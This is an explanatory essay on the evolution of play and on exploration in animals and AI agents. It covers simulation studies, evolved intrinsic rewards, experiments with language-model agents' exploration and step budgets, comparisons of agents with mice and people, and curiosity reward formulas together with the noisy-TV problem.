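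In one version of the model, play and foraging both improve the animal's ability to escape predators. Predators kill an unskilled animal in 0.5 per cent of its foraging steps but in only 0.02 per cent of its play steps. Mallpress and Špinka used stochastic dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, to calculate the best choice in every situation. For an animal that starts with reserves of 100 units, the best policy was to play in all its free time until the parent stopped feeding it, and then mostly to forage. Even though the parent supplies 2.1 units a step on average, 50 steps of play reduce the animal's reserves by 45 units. The loss is worthwhile because the animal becomes better at escaping before it has to forage among predators.

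Animals with very low reserves did best to forage, even though play was useful, so a drop in play among hungry animals does not show that play is useless. Very well-fed animals are more informative, because surplus resource theory suggests that they should play, while in this version they should rest. They can reach maturity without taking further risks. But that prediction depends on what play teaches. In another version, where play improved the chance of mating and foraging did not, very well-fed animals should play, and some play remained worthwhile even when it used 14 units a step.

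The predator version works only if play is much safer than foraging. For an unskilled animal, foraging had to be about six times as dangerous as playing for play to take up at least 5 per cent of free time. South American fur seals may not meet that condition, because sea lions often kill pups that are playing in tidal pools.

### How useless play can spread

Could play spread if it taught nothing at all? Auerbach, Kanarek and Burghardt (2015), in *To play or not to play?*, tested this with a simulated population:

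1. Each generation starts with a fresh supply of food, which declines over time.
2. An animal forages when its energy falls below a threshold, and otherwise rests. Its success depends on its skill and on how much food is left.
3. Animals reproduce once, without mating, and then die.
4. A mutation makes some animals play at times when others would rest. Play uses energy, makes death more likely than resting does and has no direct benefit.

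The mutation became fixed, meaning every animal carried it, and the population kept spending a small share of its time on play.

Auerbach and colleagues explain the result as spite, which in biology means behaviour that harms the animal itself but may harm others more. Players burn more energy, so the shared food runs out sooner and non-players suffer.

This explanation requires play to reduce other animals' offspring by more than it reduces the player's own. Suppose that ten animals would each leave one surviving offspring. One of them starts to play, which lowers its own expected number to 0.95 and, by using up food, lowers everyone else's to 0.90. The player now contributes 0.95 of 9.05 offspring, or 10.5 per cent of the next generation, up from 10 per cent, even though the population shrinks. If the food shortage also lowered the player's number by 0.10, to 0.85, its share would fall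 to 9.5 per cent and play would tend to die out.

The shortage therefore has to hurt non-players more than players, and sharing a food supply does not guarantee that. The foraging rule may create this difference. Playing burns energy, so a player drops below the foraging threshold sooner and starts looking for food while there is still plenty, whereas a resting animal starts later, when less is left. If this is the reason, a mutant that foraged early without playing would get the same head start while using less energy, and should replace the players. Adding such a mutant to the simulation would test the idea.

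Spite also works best when few animals compete for the same food. The player in the example reduces its nine competitors' offspring by 0.90 in total. Spread over 9,999 competitors, the same reduction would be less than 0.0001 each, too little to outweigh the player's own loss of 0.05. In small populations, however, a harmful mutation can also spread by chance. A mutation with no effect on survival becomes fixed in about one run in N, where N is the number of animals, so chance is a poor explanation only if play becomes fixed clearly more often than that.

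When Auerbach and colleagues let play improve foraging ability, play evolved quickly and the animals spent more and more time on it, but eventually the population of players collapsed and play disappeared. A likely reason is that the players became so good at foraging that they exhausted the food. Each animal gained by finding food faster than its neighbours, but a whole population of skilled foragers could run out of food before enough of them reproduced. If so, the collapse depends on food not growing back within a generation and on the absence of other limits on numbers, such as predators. Playful species have survived in nature, so they must usually avoid this outcome.

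Auerbach and colleagues suggest that useful play could develop from useless play when resources expand. This fits surplus resource theory's account of how play began. In the simulation, however, play spreads because food is limited, even though individuals play when they have energy to spare. With unlimited food, playing would use up energy without harming competitors.

### When a young animal should stop playing

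Grunloh and Mangel's *State-dependent behavioral theory and the evolution of play* appeared in the same 2015 special issue, according to NIMBioS, an American institute for mathematical biology. As Mallpress and Špinka describe it, the model follows one animal's choices instead of a competing population. At each step the animal either plays, which builds skill, or leaves the model. Skill fades with time, so playing for longer has a downside, and the animal's fitness depends on its skill at the end.

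In a model like this, an animal should stop playing once it gains too little skill from play. For example, an animal that loses 3 units of skill over the period of a bout should keep playing if it gains 10 units from the bout, but stop if it gains only 2. Play would then decline as the animal becomes more skilled, even with plenty of food, which may partly explain why well-fed laboratory rats play less as they grow up.

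In Grunloh and Mangel's model, an animal whose play taught it nothing would stop playing at once. The model therefore cannot explain why useless play spread in Auerbach and colleagues' simulation, because that result depended on competitors and the model includes only one animal. It also cannot show a population collapsing because it ate too much of its food supply, so it may make useful play look more secure than it is.

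### Selecting the reward instead of the behaviour

In these models, evolution shapes when an animal plays. Animals that learn also inherit preferences about what is rewarding, which affect what they learn to do. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, review evidence that animals do not learn this preference by associating exploration with food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn the association. Exploration also stays rewarding without further pairing with food, whereas learned rewards fade once the pairing stops. Evolution therefore seems to have made exploration rewarding in itself.

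Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, developed a way to study how this could happen. They treat fitness and reward as separate quantities. Fitness scores the agent's whole life, for instance by how much it ate. Reward is the signal that the agent learns from while it is alive. The best reward function is the one whose learners end up with the highest fitness:

best reward function = the r with the highest average F(h)

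Here r is a candidate reward function, h is the history of an agent that learns from r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and the average covers many environments. One candidate simply rewards the agent whenever its fitness rises. The best reward function can't do worse than this candidate, because the search includes it. The experiments can show how much better another reward function does and what it rewards.

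The researchers had a computer try many reward functions and pick the one that gave the highest fitness, without simulating mutation or inheritance. This identifies what selection would favour, but not whether a population would evolve it. AI developers search in a similar way when they try several reward functions and keep the one that produces the best agent.

One of the 2010 experiments puts a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid. The rows are corridors connected only on the left, and one has a worm at its right end. The bird can detect the worm only from the same square. After it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The bird lives for 10,000 steps, and its fitness is the number of worms it eats.

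The bird learns a model of the grid and uses it to plan, but the model takes into account only what the bird can observe at that moment. It therefore has no way to use the fact that the bird has just searched a corridor. Singh and colleagues gave the bird a reward with two parts, each with its own weight β:

reward = βF × eating + βc × (1 − 1/c)

Eating is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The exploration part is 0 for repeating an action from one step ago, 0.9 for one from ten steps ago and 0.99 for one from 100 steps ago. The results are averages over 200 simulated environments:

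| Reward | Weight on eating (βF) | Weight on exploration (βc) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it usually got stuck. Its model predicted food where it had eaten before, but the next worm was always in a different corridor. Random movement avoided this problem, but the reward for exploration did nearly seven times better than random movement because it made the bird search systematically. The bird also needed some reward for eating, since otherwise, when it found a worm, it would have eaten it only by chance.

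Exploration was so valuable here because the bird could not remember where it had searched. By a rough count, a bird that knew the grid and remembered which corridors it had checked could eat a worm about every nine steps, or more than 1,000 in its life, without any bonus for exploring. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations. They also cite Samuelson and Swinkels's argument that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by valuing only its number of descendants. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues report that a well-chosen reward can likewise help agents with limited computing power.

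A short life is another limitation. In the 2009 study, Singh and colleagues placed agents in a grid with two boxes that held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Under the best reward function, a hungry agent normally lost 0.05 reward per step, but only 0.01 when a box was half-open. Agents with this reward therefore learned to open empty boxes and were ready when food appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that boxes led to food. Opening empty boxes resembles the play of young animals because it had no immediate use but helped later.

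Too much reward for opening boxes was harmful. Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but Singh and colleagues report that these agents did not take the time to eat the food that their fitness depended on.

A reward that leaves out a necessary activity can cause the opposite problem. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that simulated agents learning from an energy-based reward lost interest in mating, so learning worked against evolution. Adding a reward for mating solved the problem.

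### When a learned behaviour becomes inborn

An evolved reward can also become unnecessary. Ackley and Littman (1991) simulated agents whose genes set the starting connections of two neural networks. The action network controlled the agent's behavior and changed as the agent learned. The evaluation network scored how good the agent's situation was, supplying the learning signal, and stayed fixed for life. Evolution could therefore change both what agents did from birth and what they learned to do.

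Suppose agents must at first learn to flee from predators. Those whose evaluation network rates a nearby predator as bad learn to flee and survive, so selection preserves the genes behind that rating. Later, a mutation in the action network produces agents that flee from birth. Their descendants take over because they avoid the dangerous period of learning. The evaluation genes now make little difference to survival, so mutations can build up in them until the learning signal is weak or even wrong. Ackley and Littman observed this kind of decay and concluded that a well-adapted action network had shielded a badly adapted evaluation network from selection.

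This protection is limited while agents are still learning, because a wrong signal can train an agent out of a good habit. Agents that lost the habit would then die more often, so selection would act on the signal again.

Whether a reward for exploration would decay in the same way depends on how much of the behaviour agents can inherit. Opening boxes was useful in all of Singh and colleagues' box environments, so agents could in principle be born doing it. But the corners holding the boxes varied between environments, and the worms moved throughout the bird's life, so no fixed route could replace searching. A general habit of searching might still become inborn, and agents would then explore without any reward for it until learning or further mutations changed the habit.

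## Would a trained AI agent need a drive to explore?

Animals can inherit a tendency to explore, but most of what an animal learns in its lifetime dies with it. AI developers can instead copy everything a trained agent has learned into a new one. In the essay *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that copying removes the need for play, and that curiosity may be unnecessary too.

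### The argument from copying

Branwen's case against play has five steps:

1. Young animals play to learn to control their bodies. A kitten can afford to trip over its paws while pouncing, but an adult that hunted so badly would starve.
2. Every kitten has to learn this afresh, because nobody can put a trained adult's brain into a kitten and the genome cannot hold everything a cat learns.
3. That limit comes from biology and does not apply to all minds. Developers could copy the weights (the trained parameters) of a robot cat, or "catbot", into every new body.
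4. Each body differs slightly, so a new catbot would have to adjust. A network can learn to do this in seconds or minutes if its training varied the simulated bodies and surroundings every time.
5. If the catbots still adjusted badly, they could pool their recorded experience and keep training on it until they adjusted well.

The argument treats play only as practice, but if surplus resource theory is right, an animal or a machine could play without needing to. Copying also preserves skills but doesn't create them, so some agent has to learn to pounce before others can copy the skill. The copies may also be unprepared for situations that no earlier agent faced.

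Curiosity, in Branwen's view, emerges from training only where it raises reward. That requires four conditions:

- The surroundings contain novelty that the agent could not have prepared for, but not so much that information is worthless.
- The agent can turn what it learns into reward. Plants can't, and are never curious.
- The agent lives long enough to recover the cost of learning.
- The agent can remember what it found.

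Even where all four hold, developers may have substitutes for curiosity. Existing data or simulated training may already cover the problem, a large fleet of robots may come across enough cases in ordinary work, or some random actions may be enough. Developers could also make each robot act as if one particular theory of the world were certainly true. Some robots would succeed and others fail, and the shared model would learn from both, so the fleet would explore without any robot being curious.

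An agent may have a drive to explore even if it does not need one. Training reliably removes a habit only if the habit lowers reward, and wasting a few steps in a thousand may barely lower it. A reward for exploring can also help an agent with limited abilities, as it helped the simulated bird that could not remember its searches.

Human psychology offers another argument that advanced AI would have such motives. People read, play and solve puzzles without being paid, and payment can even weaken their interest. A machine with human-like general intelligence might also come to value some activities for their own sake, so such behaviour could be a sign that AI was approaching that level. But developers already give internal rewards to very simple agents, for instance for keeping their choices varied, so responding to such rewards does not show advanced intelligence. Activities that look useless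 in people may also have a hidden use, or be side effects of tendencies that are useful elsewhere. This second reply is hard to test, because someone can suggest a hidden use for almost any activity.

### When trying something new pays

A small example shows how much the number of remaining turns matters. Suppose an agent has T turns left and two options. The known option gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The untried option has a 30 per cent chance of always giving 1 and a 70 per cent chance of always giving 0, and one try reveals which.

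An agent that tries it first expects 0.3 on that turn. Afterwards it either earns 1 a turn or goes back to the known option, which averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 a turn:

trying first = 0.3 + 0.65(T − 1) = 0.65T − 0.35

never trying = 0.5T

| Turns (T) | Never trying | Trying first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 |

The first try loses 0.2 on average but adds 0.15 on each later turn, so it produces a net gain only if there are at least three turns in total. An agent that forgot the result would take the initial loss without the later gains.

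In this example, a drive to explore does harm only when one or two turns are left, as on the gambler's final pull. With three or more left, an agent that pursues only task reward would also try the new option. But in a world full of poor options, a drive to explore could waste turns for much longer.

Training can make exploration less worthwhile by improving what the agent already does. If the known option gave a reward of 0.9, the first try of the unknown option would lose 0.6 and gain only 0.03 on each later turn, so exploring would be worthwhile only if the agent had at least 22 turns. A skilled agent may therefore be right to explore less than a beginner with the same number of turns.

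Pooling experience has the opposite effect. Imagine 1,000 robots that act one after another, with one turn each. If none of them tries the new option, their total reward is 500. If the first one tries it and tells the rest, their expected total is about 650. Sharing makes the information far more valuable, but only one robot has to explore. This supports Branwen's claim that a fleet needs little curiosity per robot, provided that the result reaches the others in time and the option is equally good for all of them.

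### Exploration learned from task reward alone

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, expected that an agent could learn to explore without being rewarded for exploring only if its surroundings stayed the same for several attempts, it had memory, and its training gave weight to rewards in later attempts.

They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate the value of each available action in two settings. In one, it chose among three slot machines with unknown payout rates. In the other, it crossed a grid to a goal while avoiding holes, and earned more the sooner it arrived. After each attempt there was a fixed chance that the machines or the grid would change, which the researchers varied. On their scale, random choice scores 0 and an agent that already knows the best choices scores 1:

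| Average attempts before a change | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

The scores also depended on the size of the model's memory, which held its recent actions, observations and rewards as tokens, the small units in which language models read and write. On the slot machines, the score was still 0.55 with room for only 64 tokens but fell to −0.05 with 32. The grid required more memory because each attempt took more steps. Reducing the memory there from 1,024 tokens to 256 lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

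These scores measure reward, which is only indirect evidence of exploration. If the slot machines change after every attempt, even an agent that explores thoroughly can do no better than chance, because nothing it learns applies next time. The low scores show that exploring no longer increased the agent's reward, but it might still have been exploring. The agents' movements on the grid are more direct evidence. In early attempts the agents visited a wide range of squares, and later they mostly followed routes to the goal. In some runs an agent found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring, as we would expect if it explored only for the reward.

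Rentschler and Roberts trained the agents on records of random actions, so the designers had already supplied the exploration that training needed. The experiment fits Branwen's point that simple randomness may be enough, but it does not show that task reward alone can get an agent to start exploring.

The third condition mattered less than expected. When training gave no weight to later attempts, the slot-machine agents explored about as well as before, although by the arithmetic above they had no reason to give up any immediate reward. On the grid, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.41. The researchers suggest that the model's value estimates vary with its recent history almost as if they were random, so a machine the agent knows little about sometimes looks best. This would resemble Thompson sampling, a standard method in which an agent draws a random guess at each option's payoff from its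 current beliefs and picks the highest. They have no theoretical proof of this. If they are right, some exploration is a by-product of how the network makes estimates, rather than instrumental or the result of a drive.

Agents can also learn to explore in richer surroundings. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, placed simple agents in ForageWorld, where they must find and remember food patches and survive in arenas that differ from one another. The agents learned to explore in a structured way and to remember patches, much like foraging insects and rodents. ForageWorld seems to meet all four of Branwen's conditions, so his account predicts this result.

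### Language models with more or fewer steps

Language-model agents often explore too little even when they have the budget for it. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find the highest value in a hidden landscape. In one task, the models searched a tree in which some branches started well but soon levelled off, while others started poorly and led to the highest values. Only the best value found counted, so a bad query did no harm beyond using up one query.

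GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting reached 0.63 of the maximum on the tree with 48 queries. With the same number, a simple program that mixed exploring with following up good results reached 0.96. With 60 queries, GPT-5 reached only 0.77. The models tended to pick a branch early and follow it to the end. JafariRaviz and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may do better.

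Splitting the same 48 queries among four separate runs and keeping the best result raised GPT-5's score on the tree to 0.94. A single run could have made all of those queries, so the improvement shows how little each run explored. The separate runs resemble Branwen's fleet of robots that each commit to a different theory. On a task with a hidden curve, a small model's score rose from 0.33 to 0.62 when regular summaries replaced its long record of past queries. The summaries identified gaps and included a question about whether the model was stuck, so the improvement may come partly from prompting and partly from better use of memory.

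Agents also do not automatically adapt to a smaller budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents on coding tasks and told them at every turn how many steps, tokens or tool calls they had left. Agents trained on task success alone used about the same amount whatever the stated budget. When the reward also depended on staying within the budget, agents generally used fewer steps and tokens under tighter limits, including limits they had not seen in training.

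Some of that reduction came from making more tool calls per step. The budget-trained agents made about 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32, while the agents trained only on task success made about one. A drop in resource use is therefore poor evidence that an agent has stopped exploring.

Stating a budget in a prompt affects an agent much less directly than hunger affects a rat, which stops playing when hungry without being trained to. *BAGEN* (2026) found that even leading models estimated their budgets too optimistically and recognised late that they were failing. Developers can instead use software to make an agent explore less as its budget runs down. The search method in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) scores each possible line of work and raises the scores to a higher power as the budget shrinks. If two lines score 0.8 and 0.4, the better one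 gets two thirds of the choices at first and 94 per cent once the power reaches 4. Because the software causes this change, it isn't evidence of the agent's own tendencies.

The same step limit can also constrain one model much more than another. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer-using agents in situations of conflict, Claude Opus 5 ran out of steps in only 0.5 per cent of rounds with a limit of 20, and doubling the limit raised its success rate by 1.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash ran out in 89.2 per cent of rounds at the 20-step limit. With 40 steps, its success rate rose from 3 to 13 per cent, but it still ran out in 44.1 per cent of rounds. The paper describes its behaviour as repetitive looping, but describes the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash as investigating deeply and testing hypotheses. A step count can't distinguish looping from investigation, so researchers have to look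 at what the agent does with its steps.

Removing the step limit does not guarantee more exploration either. In *UltraHorizon* (2025), which gives agents long discovery tasks, some models submitted their answers too early when they had unlimited steps.

The timing of exploration may be more informative than the amount. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that, in a game with four slot machines, language models explored more than people at the start and less towards the end. Instrumental exploration should decline near the end, but a model could also explore less because it has settled on one machine, regardless of the game's length. Running the game at several lengths would help distinguish these explanations, since only an agent that takes the end into account should explore for longer in a longer game.

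### Mice in a labyrinth

Mice keep exploring after they have learned where the reward is, and even when there is no reward. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues connected a cage to a dark maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, and left each mouse alone for seven hours. Ten mice were thirsty and could get water only at one dead end. Another ten had food and water in the cage and no reward in the maze, though the researchers excluded one of them from the analysis because it barely entered the maze.

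Both groups spent a little under half the night in the maze. The mice without a reward spent 95 per cent of that time exploring, and the thirsty mice 84 per cent. These figures count as exploring all the time a mouse was not heading straight for the water or the exit, including some grooming and the occasional nap. The thirsty mice went on exploring even after they could run to the water without a wrong turn. They probably missed little water by exploring, because the port gave one drop and then nothing for 90 seconds.

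Rosenberg and colleagues measured efficiency by how many visits to dead ends a mouse made before it had seen half of them. A perfect searcher scores 1 and a random walker 0.23. The mice scored about 0.39, whether or not they were thirsty.

Plan2Explore is an agent that earns a curiosity reward and plans with a learned model of its surroundings. Kauvar, Doyle and Haber (2023), in *Neurobehavior of Exploring AI Agents*, tested it in a simulated 3D labyrinth and found it "dramatically less efficient than mice". So a curiosity reward doesn't guarantee good exploration, even when it is the agent's only reward.

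The mice may have had better habits for searching a maze without being any more curious. They tended to carry on through a junction instead of turning back, and to alternate left and right turns. When Rosenberg and colleagues gave these habits to a simulated random walker, it reached about 87 per cent of the mice's efficiency. The habits varied by only about 3 per cent between mice, which suggests they may be largely inborn. If so, a mouse enters its first maze with an advantage that Plan2Explore lacked.

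*Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) compared how quickly mice and an agent called Dreamer approached an object that was either present from the start or added later. Mice were faster when the object was added later, whereas Dreamer was slower. Changing which past experiences Dreamer trained on most made it respond to the late object as quickly as to the early one. An agent can therefore be slow to investigate because of how it learns, as well as because it lacks a reward for novelty.

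Exploring widely before there is any task may be useful later. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) trained the same prediction model on the paths of different mice from Rosenberg's labyrinth. Paths from mice that had explored more widely gave the model a better organised internal map, although this result is only a correlation. Experiments on artificial agents had shown the same pattern.

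Animals and agents differ more when there is danger. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, compared mice with reinforcement-learning agents in a maze with a predator, and found that the agents readily risked "death" to finish slightly sooner. A standard agent never stopped to wait in 1,000 runs and took about 7 steps on average, compared with 14 for the mice. A modified agent in the same paper took about 14 steps and overlapped with the mice in 86 per cent of the places visited, up from 21 per cent for the standard agent. The standard agent's narrow, direct routes therefore came from how its developers had set it up, and are not inevitable in artificial agents.

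### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

People explore well without a score, too. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 children aged 8 to 12, 24 adults and several kinds of agent in Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft where players gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters. The researchers showed people the controls but gave them no goal, and let them play for up to 20 minutes. The researchers counted achievements, such as making a pickaxe, and measured how much of the map each player visited.

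NovelD agents earned a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and APT agents earned one for spreading their time over many different situations. A third type earned reward for the achievements themselves, and a fourth acted at random. The researchers trained 13 agents of each of the first three types for a million steps each. Adults took about 2,700 actions on average and children about 1,300.

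Adults explored further than both types of curious agent on every measure. NovelD agents did about as well as children except in covering the map, and APT agents did worse than NovelD agents on most measures. The 2025 preprint *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* reports that agents took more than 100 times as many interactions as humans to reach similar performance.

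Agents that earned reward for achievements beat the curious agents on most measures, and matched adults on the average number of achievements per game. Designers who know what they want an agent to find may therefore do better to reward the agent directly for finding it. But most of the measures count achievements, so the comparison favours agents that earned reward for them. It can't show which agents would cope best with a goal the designers didn't foresee.

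Prior knowledge explains part of people's lead over the agents. Most of the children and about half the adults had played Minecraft, and all of them knew what trees and axes were for, whereas the agents started from nothing. Lidayan and colleagues report that Minecraft experience made little difference, but general knowledge may have helped a lot. The agents were more like kittens than like Branwen's catbots, which begin with everything that earlier catbots learned.

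The researchers may also have chosen poor curiosity rewards. People who achieved more also scored higher on empowerment, a measure of how much a player can control what happens next, but the researchers did not train agents to seek it because calculating it takes a lot of computation. APT agents did not even achieve the most variety when the researchers counted only things that players could directly affect. They may have pursued meaningless differences, such as the exact position of trees.

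The Crafter results come from games played throughout each agent's training, while it was still receiving reward. They show how well agents explore when rewarded for it, but not whether a drive to explore would remain once the reward stopped.

### Where the comparison with animals fails

Several features of an animal's life have possible counterparts in AI agents, but each pairing fails somewhere:

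| Animals | Possible counterpart in agents | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Computing power or tokens | Hunger affects an animal's body and motives. A smaller token budget may not change an agent's behaviour until the tokens run out, unless training has taught it to economise, as in Lamb and colleagues' experiments. |
| Free time | Steps that the task does not need | A fed animal still has time to fill. Many agents stop as soon as they finish the task, so they have no free time in which to explore. |
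| Predators | Penalties, or failures that end the attempt | Death ends an animal's learning. An agent can usually start again with its weights intact, and may accept a high risk of "death" for a small gain. |
| Lifespan | Number of steps in an attempt | An animal has to use most of what it learns before it dies. Developers can train later agents on one agent's discoveries, so information can pay off after the attempt ends. |
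| Inheritance | Copied weights | Animals inherit genes and some inborn habits, but not most of what their parents learned. A copied agent keeps everything stored in its weights, including any habit of exploring that is no longer useful. |

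## When does a curiosity reward run out?

During training, a curiosity reward may fade by itself as the agent learns, or it may keep paying at the same rate however much the agent knows. The outcome depends on the formula and on the agent's surroundings. Six kinds of reward are common:

| Curiosity reward | Formula for one step | Does it fade as the agent learns? |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of earlier visits | Yes, in places the agent keeps revisiting |
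| Prediction error | (predicted next observation − actual next observation)² | Only where the next observation is predictable |
| Random network distillation | (predictor's output − output of a fixed random network)² | Usually, unless new images keep arriving |
| Learning progress | earlier prediction error − current prediction error | Yes, once predictions stop improving |
| Information gain | uncertainty before an observation − uncertainty after it | Yes, if the agent's model can represent the truth |
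| Empowerment | the most information that the agent's choice of actions can carry about a later state | No |

An observation is usually a long list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel on a screen, so the software adds up or averages the squared errors over the list. It then multiplies the result by β, the weight on the curiosity reward.

### Counting visits

With β at 0.1, a place that the agent has already visited N times pays:

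bonus = 0.1/√(N + 1)

The curiosity reward for visiting a place is 0.1 on the first visit, 0.05 on the fourth and 0.02 on the 25th. If the assigned task gives a reward of 0.02 per step, then after the 25th visit the curiosity reward is smaller than the task reward.

This compares only single steps, but training increases the return, which includes later rewards. Suppose a corridor has had 1,000 visits and gives a bonus of only 0.003, but leads to ten places the agent has never seen. Walking through it and visiting all ten gives about 1.0 in 11 steps (ignoring the discount), while the task would give 0.22 in the same time. The agent therefore gets more reward if it keeps using the corridor long after the corridor's own bonus has faded.

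The bonus lasts longer in a large world. Visiting every place 25 times takes 2,500 steps in a world of 100 places and 25 million steps in a world of a million. In a changing world, the bonus may never run out. If one step in four leads somewhere new, the agent averages a bonus of at least 0.025 per step, which is more than it gets from the task.

The designer also has to decide which states to treat as the same. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, point out that in most settings of interest an agent sees many states only once, which makes a plain count useless. If every slightly different screen is treated as new, N stays at zero and the bonus is 0.1 everywhere, so it never fades but also doesn't guide the agent.

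Pseudo-counts, which *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced, get around this by estimating how familiar an observation is. A model gives the observation a probability ρ before training on it and ρ′ after training on it once more:

pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the pseudo-count is about 1, so the observation is nearly new. If it rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99. A screen the agent has never seen can therefore earn a small bonus if it resembles familiar ones.

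### The noisy-TV problem

An agent with a prediction-error reward trains a model to predict what it will observe after each action, and gets more reward when the prediction is further off. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games. The reward faded in parts of a game that the agents came to know well. Dying sent them back to the start, which they had seen so often that it gave them very little reward, so they learned to stay alive.

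A curiosity reward based on prediction error doesn't fade where outcomes are random. More data reduces the error that comes from the agent's ignorance, but not the error that comes from randomness. For a fair coin that shows 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. With β at 0.1, the agent gets a reward of 0.025 per toss for as long as it keeps tossing, which is more than the 0.02 it would get from the task. An agent could keep watching a television showing static for the same reason, so researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

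Burda and colleagues tested agents with a curiosity reward in a maze of nine rooms with a goal in the furthest one. The agents typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although agents sometimes reached the goal consistently if training went on long enough.

Less obvious sources of randomness have the same effect. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards. The software sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next. An agent with a prediction-error reward ended up going back and forth between two rooms and scored lower than an agent with no curiosity reward.

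The same paper proposes random network distillation (RND), in which the agent no longer has to predict the future. Two neural networks receive the current observation. One has random parameters that never change, and the other trains to reproduce its output. The trained network's error serves as the curiosity reward, which is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks with repetition. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the trained network never has to predict a random result. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) considers it a serious drawback that the reward eventually disappears.

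Static can still attract an RND agent, because each new random picture is unfamiliar. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), one room of a four-room maze added a random number to the agent's observations. RND agents spent roughly two to four times as long there as agents trained to reach a specified goal. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that a television produced the highest RND rewards in a 3D maze. If the static repeats a limited set of pictures, the predictor can learn them all and the bonus fades, but an endless supply of new ones may sustain it.

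Rare experiences can also keep an RND bonus from fading. Burda and colleagues noticed that once agents had collected all the game rewards they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggest that such moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience.

One common adjustment, dividing the bonus by a running estimate of how much the curiosity returns vary, may slow the fading further. Burda and colleagues did this to keep the bonus on a consistent scale. If the raw bonus and the estimate both halve, the agent's reward stays the same. An estimate that averages over a long history falls more slowly than the raw bonus, so the reward still fades, but later than the raw bonus does.

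### Paying for improvement

A learning-progress reward pays for getting better at predicting. The coin's error is 0.25 both before and after more practice, so it earns nothing.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, built a version called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It uses the logarithm of the error:

reward = expected log error before the latest update − log error now

If practice cuts the error from 0.4 to 0.1, the reward is about 1.4. A second network estimates the earlier error by learning how large errors were before the latest update. Hou and colleagues show that comparing two individual errors instead can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that the reward is zero exactly when the agent gains no information. Otherwise, the minimum possible reward rises with the information gained,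 but a larger reward doesn't necessarily mean the agent gained more information.

In a test with pictures of handwritten digits, one picture always led to itself and another led to a random digit. LPM's reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. An earlier remedy, from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), subtracts the expected noise from the prediction error. Its reward took about 400 steps to fall to zero and differed between the two pictures until then.

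Hou and colleagues also used Mountain Car, a simulated car with a position and a speed. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. They divided the possible situations into 100 groups and measured how many each agent visited:

| Curiosity reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
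| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error, controllable features only | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but without noise LPM explored less than two of the alternatives. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because the researchers did only five runs and LPM's results varied widely. The last row shows the limits of another remedy, which ignores anything the agent's actions don't affect. That should filter out a television that is always on, but here the agent's own action produced the noise.

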